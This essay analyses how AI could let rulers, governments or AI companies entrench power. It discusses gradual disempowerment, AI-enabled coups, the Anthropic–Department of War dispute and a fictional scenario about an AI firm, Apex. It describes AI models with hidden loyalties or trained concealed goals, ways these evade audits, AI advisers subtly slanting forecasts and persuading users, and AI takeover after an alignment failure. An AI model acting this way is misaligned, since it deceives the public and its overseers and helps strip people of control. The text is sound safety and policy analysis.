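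German radio supports this argument strongly because the transmitters stayed the same while the people in charge changed. But it also shows that existing institutions are a fragile protection, since the Weimar Republic had elections, courts and a free press until early 1933. The evidence on surveillance exports is weaker than it may seem, because countries that became stable democracies differ from others in many ways, and the data stop in 2021, before governments could buy today's AI.

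Selection is a more serious problem for anyone drawing general lessons, because people remember the technologies that accompanied an upheaval. East Asia had printing for centuries before Gutenberg without anything like the Reformation, so printing cannot have been enough on its own. Someone who studied only the Arab Spring uprisings might conclude that mobile phones cause revolutions, but Manacorda and Tesei found no average effect across Africa.

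There are also very few technologies to compare. A study of 958 German districts contains extensive evidence about who voted for the Nazis, but only one case of a dictator taking over a national radio system. Comparisons within a country can miss its government's response. If the social network VK makes one Russian city more likely to protest than another, Russia as a whole may not have become harder to rule, because the government could react by taking over VK everywhere. Adding grain, railways, mass armies and oil still leaves only a handful of cases, which differ in almost every other respect.

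AI also differs from these technologies in that it could automate many kinds of work at once, a point 80,000 Hours emphasises. The printing press replaced scribes, but princes still needed soldiers and tax collectors, and the new industry needed typesetters, paper makers and booksellers. Facial recognition replaced some patrol officers but created work for people who could interpret its results. When a technology replaces one group of workers, rulers still depend on the others. If AI replaced most workers within a few decades, there might be no group left whose refusal to cooperate could stop the government.

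No earlier technology has made a ruler permanently secure, and people often exaggerated what new technologies would do. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed in 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio, but Adena and colleagues found an effect of about three percentage points. This history is a good reason to doubt confident predictions, but it is much weaker evidence that entrenchment is impossible, because every past ruler still needed a large number of people. It is therefore most useful for the period in which AI does some of the work of government and people do the rest. During that period, there is good reason to watch who controls the systems and whether the police and army still need people who might refuse an order.

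## How AI could end rulers' dependence on other people

A ruler needs workers, taxpayers, soldiers, police, officials and powerful allies. According to the dependence argument, governments serve people partly because of this need, and AI would have to replace each group in a different way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. A ruler who needed nobody might still treat people well, but people would have lost one of their main ways to demand it.

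### What AI would have to replace

Large projects need large workforces. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince these people that the work is at least acceptable. AI would end leaders' dependence on workers only if it could do physical as well as office work, including repairing power stations and data centres. Otherwise, a strike in a few essential jobs could still stop the rest of the work.

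AI has taken over more of the work in programming than in any other field, and it already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Across the American economy, AI could displace 10 to 15% of working hours over the next 15 years, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND. People would still do most of the work, but highly paid workers such as lawyers, analysts and software developers would be affected most.

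The share of income that goes to workers gives a rough idea of how much the economy needs them. In the United States, it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). AI cannot explain most of this fall, because the share was already between 54% and 57% for most of the 2010s. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the economy's productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

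A government could do without other taxpayers only if it collected enough from whoever owned the AI, which at present it could not. Individual and payroll taxes provided 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). Wenger's figure for taxes on work is lower, at about two-thirds, probably because individual income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains. In Britain, income tax and national insurance made up 42% of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, but people also pay much of the country's sales tax out of their wages.

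If AI replaced workers, much of their pay would become company profit. Price and Suresh find that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to tax this profit as heavily as wages. But if competition pushed the price of AI down to its running cost, there might be little profit to tax.

Partial automation could therefore leave governments short of money long before they could do without taxpayers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union, where most countries tax work more heavily than capital. If a government takes 40% of wages and 20% of capital income, a shift of 10% of national income from wages to capital cuts its revenue by 2% of national income. In the paper's main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services, and everyone displaced finds other work. The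 economy grows by 12%, but the deficit still rises by nearly 1% of GDP if public services grow as fast as people want.

If the government freezes services at their present level instead, the deficit falls by 1.5% of GDP. Ignoring the demand for better schools and hospitals, rather than meeting it, thus improves the budget by about 2.5% of GDP, which would tempt any government that no longer feared its voters.

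Price and Suresh recommend that the United States rely less on taxing work and more on corporate and excise taxes. This is sensible budgeting, but it would give the government less reason to care whether people had well-paid jobs. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, urges governments to pass one before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It likens governments without that incentive to those of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about both countries. Governments that do not need their people's taxes may still provide for them well, and the rulers of these two have spent oil money on health care, schools and public jobs while giving citizens little say.

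According to Kulveit and colleagues, the army and the police restrain a government in two ways. The government cannot badly mistreat the communities its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. Machines could end this dependence only if they could patrol streets, make arrests and hold territory. A ruler would not need to replace everyone, as long as a loyal automated force was strong enough to defeat the units that refused orders.

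So far, machines are much better at finding people than at arresting them. Some Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after they bought facial recognition, but officers still detain the people it identifies. In 2023 the US Department of Defense launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems, but people still have to supply and maintain them. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, yet both armies have needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

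Officials can quietly obstruct a ruler by delaying a deportation, overlooking a tax debt or leaking a plan to a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if governments succeed in controlling them, would not take bribes, build up their own power or object on grounds of conscience. To replace officials, these systems would have to apply general rules to messy cases, find out what was happening locally and settle conflicts between departments.

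Current AI systems can draft contracts and analyse legal documents, but people usually keep the authority to decide. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister for public procurement to an AI system called Diella, but kept legal responsibility for it himself. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy" that needs no officials.

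Finally, a ruler needs a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might lead a coup. Stead and Hobbs add that heads of companies rely on boards and senior executives in a similar way. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed far fewer. AI could make a ruler's coalition unnecessary only if it could advise the ruler, run the ministries, watch for plots and carry orders directly to the lower ranks.

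No head of state today governs with AI in place of the coalition that keeps him in power. That coalition contains only dozens or hundreds of people, so replacing it would take far less computing power than replacing a workforce. But the ruler would then have to trust the AI systems, and the engineers who maintained them, as much as he had trusted his generals.

### A worked example

The source of a government's money could change its decisions. Suppose a state collects 100 a year, 80 of it from taxing work. Its people demand a concession, such as better pensions, that would cost 15. If the ruler refuses, unrest will halve the revenue from work. Refusing would cost 40, so the ruler concedes.

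Now suppose AI does most of the work. The state still collects 100, but 90 comes from AI companies and only 10 from people's work. The same unrest would cost 5, which is less than the concession, so the ruler refuses.

The ruler breaks even when work yields 30, because unrest would then destroy 15, which is what the concession costs. More generally, if work yields revenue *W*, unrest destroys a fraction *u* of it and the concession costs *c*, a ruler who cares only about revenue concedes when *uW* is greater than *c*. The ruler therefore still concedes as *W* falls from 80 to 31, and people could easily conclude that they had lost no influence. Cheaper concessions last longer, so when work yields only 10, the ruler would still grant anything that cost less than 5.

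The example assumes that unrest is certain and that it affects only the revenue from work. Protesters might also block data centres or cut power lines. If this reduced the revenue from AI by more than a ninth, the total loss would exceed 15 and the ruler would concede after all. The example also leaves out repression, which could be expensive or fail, as well as courts, elections and the ruler's own sense of right and wrong.

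The state's revenue might also grow. If it collected 1,000, a concession of 15 would be trivial, and even a slightly sympathetic ruler might grant it. This makes generous pensions more likely than free elections, because a ruler who lost an election would lose control of the whole 1,000.

### Gradual disempowerment

The ruler in this example calculates what to do about his people, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose their influence without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this scenario with the sudden AI takeovers described in most earlier research on catastrophic risk. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. Another is that the systems depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and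 colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

Competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human managers may lose to a rival whose AI decides faster and costs less, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers can handle. Employers also pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for software. If students and firms expect AI to take over a profession, they will stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes replacement more likely.

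People can buy things mainly because they earn wages, and companies produce what people will buy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. If wages shrank, companies would have less reason to serve ordinary people. Some people might live comfortably on shares or state benefits while a growing part of the economy served other purposes. In the worst case, AI systems would outcompete people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford necessities.

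Culture shapes what people want. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney did little harm, but users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave similarly.

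A state could try to correct a failing economy by, for instance, taxing AI companies and supporting the people they put out of work, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can reduce citizens' influence over the state. Citizens who live on state payments have no taxes to withhold, and the state can threaten to cut them off. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, win more favourable laws and grow further. In this way, losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce each other.

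In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, power could pass to AI systems, or to nobody in particular, rather than to a few people. For example, politicians might sign laws that AI systems had drafted and that nobody fully understood. The researchers propose measuring how many important decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing faster and more representative democratic processes. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the scenario. One of the six researchers, Deger Turan, had earlier worked on Konya and colleagues' proposal for public deliberation.

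Competition is the weakest step in this reasoning. Many countries banned child labour even though it was cheap, so profitable practices do not always spread. But campaigners won many of those bans while adult workers could strike and, increasingly, vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose their influence. That progress might be interrupted, because AI companies need customers with money, and mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or provoke hostile laws long before people became powerless.

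### Votes, consciences and citizens' own AI

Many people without economic leverage already have political influence. Pensioners cannot strike, yet elected governments spend heavily on them. American workers' share of business income has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1960, but in that period Black Americans in the South gained effective voting rights. Neither the spending nor the voting rights would be expected if political influence simply followed economic importance.

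The political influence of pensioners is weak evidence that voters would keep theirs if everyone lost their leverage at once, because pensioners live in societies that still run on human work. Their children pay taxes, and the soldiers and officials who would have to cancel an election have parents of their own. No country has had to preserve democracy when almost nobody had work or taxes to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

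Rulers and officials also act on conscience, habit and respect for the law, so it is fair to criticize the worked example for assuming a ruler who cares only about money. These motives offer less reassurance about automation, because a government that replaces its officials with AI also loses the restraint their consciences provided. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and a well-trained system might refuse more reliably than a frightened soldier. But whoever controls the training can change what the system refuses, so this safeguard would depend on a small number of people.

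Citizens will have AI too, at least if companies keep competing to sell it to them. Kulveit and colleagues want to develop AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. Such systems might help a tenant fight an eviction or a protest movement organise. They would make people better at arguing and coordinating, but would not by themselves give people anything the government needed.

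Citizens might keep some power if most of them held shares in the AI industry, which would give them both an income and some control over it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by Millidge (2025) that ownership may not be enough in a period of rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders also depend on courts and police to enforce their rights, so it would still matter who controls the state.

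### How quickly organisations can change

None of this would happen soon if governments and companies were slow to adopt AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a strong case that they will be. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already classed AI with electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology rather than an independent, superintelligent being.

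Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies see the potential but ignore the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. The researchers want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they then ask how regulators could make testing faster.

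In government, too, a model that can do a tax inspector's job does not immediately replace tax inspectors. Someone has to connect it to old databases, change the law on who may issue a tax bill, and decide who hears appeals. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to object.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. Much of governing is open-ended, so if the gap persists, AI will replace programmers well before ministers.

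The step from AI being able to do people's work to AI replacing them is uncertain. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that it could automate all occupations by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though the two questions are very similar. Progress since the survey may have made both dates too late.

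*Gradual Disempowerment* requires no sudden jump in AI capabilities, so slow adoption does not refute it. If every ministry took twenty years to automate, people could still end up with nothing to withhold from their rulers. The delay would help only if people used it to reform institutions. Kapoor and colleagues agree that institutions need serious reform, but regard them as an important source of stability in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken those institutions as they adapt. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether reform can keep up with AI than about how capable AI will become.

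The obstacles to adopting AI also vary with its use. A drug company cannot abolish the regulator that delays its product, but a ruler who wants automated police may be able to change the rules that block them. Chinese security agencies bought more facial recognition within three months of local unrest. Governments may adopt AI fastest where they most want to replace people who could refuse their orders.

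## How control of the strongest AI could become lasting control of a country

A government that wants to replace people who could refuse its orders needs AI that can do their jobs, and only a few companies make the best systems. Whoever controls those systems, such as a president who wants to stay in office, a general, or the head of an AI company, might also use them to take over the state. This would be much harder if everyone else had AI that was nearly as good.

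### Who controls the strongest AI now

No company controls everything it needs to build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Nvidia and TSMC dominate the supply of chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the computing capacity, according to figures from Stead and Hobbs. Google comes closest, since it designs its own chips and trains its own models, but it relies on TSMC to make the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from larger companies. An AI company that tried to seize power would therefore need its suppliers to support it or fail to notice.

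Few companies compete at the frontier. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches very rapid AI progress, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a company has trained a model, serving another customer is cheap. Industries with costs like these tend towards monopoly, because the largest supplier can spread the initial expense over the most customers.

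AI companies also use their best models internally for months before they sell them. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, nothing required a company to tell the public what these models could do. California has since passed a law that requires the largest developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers carry out those assessments themselves.

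Competition, free downloads and falling prices spread AI more widely. The leading companies were within a few months of each other in June 2026, according to Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), and customers could use ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeably. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's permission. The best of these come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

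Two people with the same model may get very different results if one can use much more computing power. In an essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, James Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever did in training. It might then be worth using 10,000 times as much on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI. Only the owners of large data centres could do this, even if the model were free.

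### How a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months gives a company little power while progress is gradual, but it could matter much more if AI took over AI research. The company could run huge numbers of copies of its best model as researchers, day and night, and the copies would develop a better model, which would be better at research too.

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when its AI takes over the research, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old speed. The rival then speeds up too, so it remains three months behind by the calendar, but the gap between the two companies' systems is ten times as large as before. The leader's gap over an open-weight model that was six months behind would grow in the same way.

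A company would need another advantage to lengthen its lead in calendar time as well. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it could use its early profits to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors, or sabotage them. A government could also create a lead of many years by merging the country's AI companies into a single project.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends partly on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make. Suppose that each doubling of total research to date doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times, and that doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if *r* is greater than 1, but more time if *r* is less than 1, in which case the acceleration dies out. Nobody has measured *r* well enough to know which case applies, and past data come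 from human researchers, who may run into different obstacles than AI researchers.

Research also requires experiments, which need scarce chips no matter how many researchers a company has, and new chip factories take years to build. Ideas leak when employees change jobs or spies steal them. Most importantly, rivals may automate their research at about the same time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. If so, no company yet has the advantage of automated research to itself.

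Amodei wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. There is some reason to doubt that they will do so voluntarily. The blogger rahulxyz (2026) points out in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023 and have released ever stronger models since. A government could force them to slow down, but if it did so by taking over the research, it would gain the lead itself.

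### What an AI-enabled coup would require

In a coup, a small group takes power by force or the threat of force. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Sometimes a few battalions were enough, if they could keep other units from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to the most powerful systems could make coups much easier, even in these countries.

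An AI is loyal to one leader if it puts that person's instructions above the law and everyone else's instructions. Leaders have to earn the loyalty of human staff, but they could have developers build it into AI, perhaps without anyone intending a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, the armed forces buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, the lawful commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which should take priority.

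More time might not solve this problem. Officials may disagree about what is lawful in a constitutional crisis, and many people would be uneasy about an armed robot that could refuse an order its commander considered legal. But replacing soldiers with robots that could not refuse would remove the protection that soldiers' consciences now provide.

An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while secretly advancing someone else's interests. An executive whose company had already automated its research would be best placed to arrange this, because no human colleague would have to take part. Each generation of models could then build the loyalty into the next, and the army or the civil service could eventually adopt some of these models.

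Researchers have already trained models that behave well until they encounter a particular cue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed goal and challenged four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment is encouraging about audits with full access, but these auditors did not face a company whose AI was far better than theirs.

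Letting only a few people use AI that greatly exceeds human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design could be dangerous, even if no army or ministry used AI. Companies have good reasons to keep such abilities from the public, and perhaps from most of their own employees. But a chief executive or head of state might demand an exemption, citing productivity or national security. Many researchers now need access to the strongest models to do their jobs. If AI replaced those researchers, only the people at the top might still have access, and they could conceal how capable their systems had become.

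These dangers can reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide AI systems' loyalties from outside auditors. A head of state could ask it how to get loyal systems adopted. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that all of this would take AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. AI has since become far better at software and research, while armies still consist mainly of people. Exclusive access to very capable models could therefore come well before any robot army.

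### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues first propose that the documents AI companies publish on how their models should behave could require models to follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system or get around security. Contracts with governments could contain similar limits. They also argue that no single person in the armed forces should control enough AI to stage a coup, so the most serious orders might need approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one company, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models would not affect the whole force.

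To enforce the rules, independent groups would try to make models break them, and auditors would examine models, training data and training code. Companies would record how employees used the strongest systems and review the records for suspicious patterns. Their security would also have to prevent their own senior executives from obtaining versions without safeguards. Misuse would be hard to detect from one conversation, because the early stages of a plot may look like ordinary lobbying, and someone looking for a security flaw may intend to fix it.

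The remaining proposals would give more people the means to resist. Companies would disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power. They would share the strongest abilities with legislators, auditors and other parts of government when those abilities are too dangerous to release to everyone. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI research into one government project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

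A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. The researchers reply that the leader would need other people's agreement to remove some of them, and that many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. They also hope powerful people will support limits now, while none of them can be sure who will be able to seize power later. They think such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts immediately. This seems too optimistic, because nobody has tested these safeguards against a leader with superhuman AI. Still, making a coup harder is useful even if it remains possible.

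### How likely this is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far better than human experts at nearly every kind of thinking, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

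Most of this risk involves a head of government, and two routes account for the largest shares of it. In the first, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler would already command the army and police and face few independent courts, and would need AI mainly for an advantage over other countries. In the second, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. The head of government commands an army, which the company lacks, and the company's technology might help the head of government overcome legal and political limits.

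Routes in which the leader of an AI company acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Governments can regulate a company, cut off its electricity or arrest its executives, and companies have no comparable power over governments. Cotra gives a reason to worry more about companies. If countries need AI to protect themselves from other people's AI, their armed forces could become wholly dependent on it, and a government might hesitate to shut down the company that supplied its defences.

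All these figures are largely guesses. The essay combines its author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a forecast into steps makes the reasoning easier to check but does not make the forecast accurate. If a route needs five things to happen, each with a 75% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 24%. At 65% each, it would be 12%, and at 85% each, 44%. Few people can reliably tell a 65% chance from a 75% chance for events that have never happened.

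The 23% also applies only if both assumptions hold. If there were a 30% chance that they do, these routes would contribute 0.30 × 0.23, or about 7%, to the overall chance that so few people end up in control. A 70% chance would give about 16%, and a 10% chance about 2%. None of these figures is the total risk, since a small group might take control without superintelligence. If alignment failed, a group might also seize power and then lose it to its own AI.

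A 7% risk would still be large for an outcome that might be permanent. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages, because it reflects the armies, police and legal authority that governments already have. The ranking also suggests that rules for AI companies alone are not enough, because governments write those rules and could break or change them.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

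A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could limit a government's use of its models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department in January to require that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused two days later.

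On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government usually gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile foreign governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

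Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin's order left the department free to stop using Claude. But the government could not respond to a contract dispute by telling all federal agencies to cut ties with the company or by barring military contractors from unrelated business with it, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

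On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The court found "ample support" for the view that Claude's continued use in the department's systems was a risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was considering its options that day. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, the exclusion still stood in October, and lawyers were advising military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

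The democratic argument for the government's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and few people would want a company to decide how an army may fight. But a rule that permits any lawful use protects people only as well as the law does. Law usually changes more slowly than technology, and a government that wants to weaken legal limits on surveillance may be able to reinterpret them in secret.

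Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how AI could concentrate power. The dispute is also evidence about the safeguards proposed by Davidson and colleagues, who observe that governments cannot change a supplier's terms of service on their own. That was true here, but the department could still exclude the supplier and look for another with fewer conditions. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for one to dominate, but easier for a government to find a company that will do what it wants. Limits in contracts would be much stronger if every leading company insisted on the same ones, or if Congress put them into law.

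### Why such control might last, and why it might not

Many leaders who take power in a coup soon lose it. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. That chance rises to 37% if the annual risk is 1%, and to 90% if it is 0.1%. To make a regime last, AI would have to remove most of the ordinary causes of collapse, such as mutinies, strikes and the ruler's death.

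AI could reduce several of these dangers, partly by ending the need for workers and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues point out that loyal AI could replace even the allies who helped a leader take power, leaving nobody close enough to organise a second coup. AI trained to preserve the regime's goals could also make succession less dangerous when the ruler died.

Stead and Hobbs add that a society's dependence on AI could make a change of government harder. If the same systems ran the hospitals, the electricity grid and pension payments, people who wanted to remove the ruler might fear losing all three. The longer the arrangement lasted, the fewer people would remember how to do the work without AI.

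Each of these advantages has a weakness. Systems that obey whoever holds the controls would also obey someone who stole them, as German radio served the Nazis after they took it over from the government that had built it up. The engineers who maintained the systems would have the best chance of stealing the controls. A group of 25 would have to agree on whose instructions took priority, and each member would have reason to fear being the first to lose access. A ruler who replaced all the others with AI would have no independent way to tell whether the AI was still loyal.

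The regime would also need to replace its chips as they wore out or fell behind those of its rivals. The most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, and they rely on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make. Foreign governments could cut off the supply of chips and machines to a regime they feared. The regime could still use the data centres it already had, and with superhuman AI it might eventually learn to make the chips and machines itself, but its opponents would have time to act before then.

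Other countries may be the most important obstacle to lasting control. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a summary of their report posted on the forum LessWrong, warns that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to seize the country that leads in AI, probably the United States, and expand from there. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also argues that the first project to build AI as capable as people might become a world government in practice, because its governing board would by default control that AI and any superintelligence it later built.

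Several other countries have nuclear weapons, however, and could threaten to use them long before a regime became unbeatable. A large enough technical lead might weaken that threat. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast episode, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed whether American dominance in space launches could one day undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expected the United States to build the capability but not use it. A leader who had just taken over the country by force would be less likely to show such restraint.

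## How institutions could bypass the public without breaking the law

A coup is dangerous for whoever attempts it, and a company or a president may be able to get the same decisions made lawfully. Elections can continue while important decisions move to places where voters have little influence. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a story about a fictional company, Apex AI.

In 2029 Apex develops AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council of officials and AI executives. Apex uses its lead to get three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

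By 2032 most federal tax revenue comes from AI companies, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with its rival Paradox AI, because the combined company would control 60% of the computing power used for American AI. But the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would wreck the economy and let China pull ahead, so the proposal goes no further. By 2035 the two companies' executives are powerful enough to seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because every major decision already suits them.

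### How the merger escapes public control

Voters hear little about the council's choices because its work is secret. Later, AI systems from Apex and Paradox draft most of the proposals it considers. Whoever drafts the proposals can leave out options, such as allowing the merger on condition that the new company gives universities and courts access to its best models. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up for decision, as well as by winning an open dispute.

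In the story, the president can legally ignore the council's forecast, but would have to risk the economy on a hunch. The council's AI systems subtly favour Apex, and weaker models cannot detect this. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) urges policymakers to depend less on the views of people who work in the industry. To do so, a government would need its own experts and computers before a dispute began.

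Executives who rigged the government's forecasts would probably be breaking the law. But 80,000 Hours points out that AI advice could also favour a company because nobody had thought carefully about how training might skew it. In that case, there might be no crime to prosecute.

Meanwhile, citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Experiments suggest that such advice could have some effect on people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They tended to write in favour of that side, and their own opinions also moved towards it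 in a survey afterwards.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, but these methods also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference, which is a reason to doubt that AI lobbyists would gain much by studying each legislator's personality. 80,000 Hours also imagines lobbyists offering legislators money and superhuman AI help with their re-election campaigns, which could work even on legislators who are hard to persuade.

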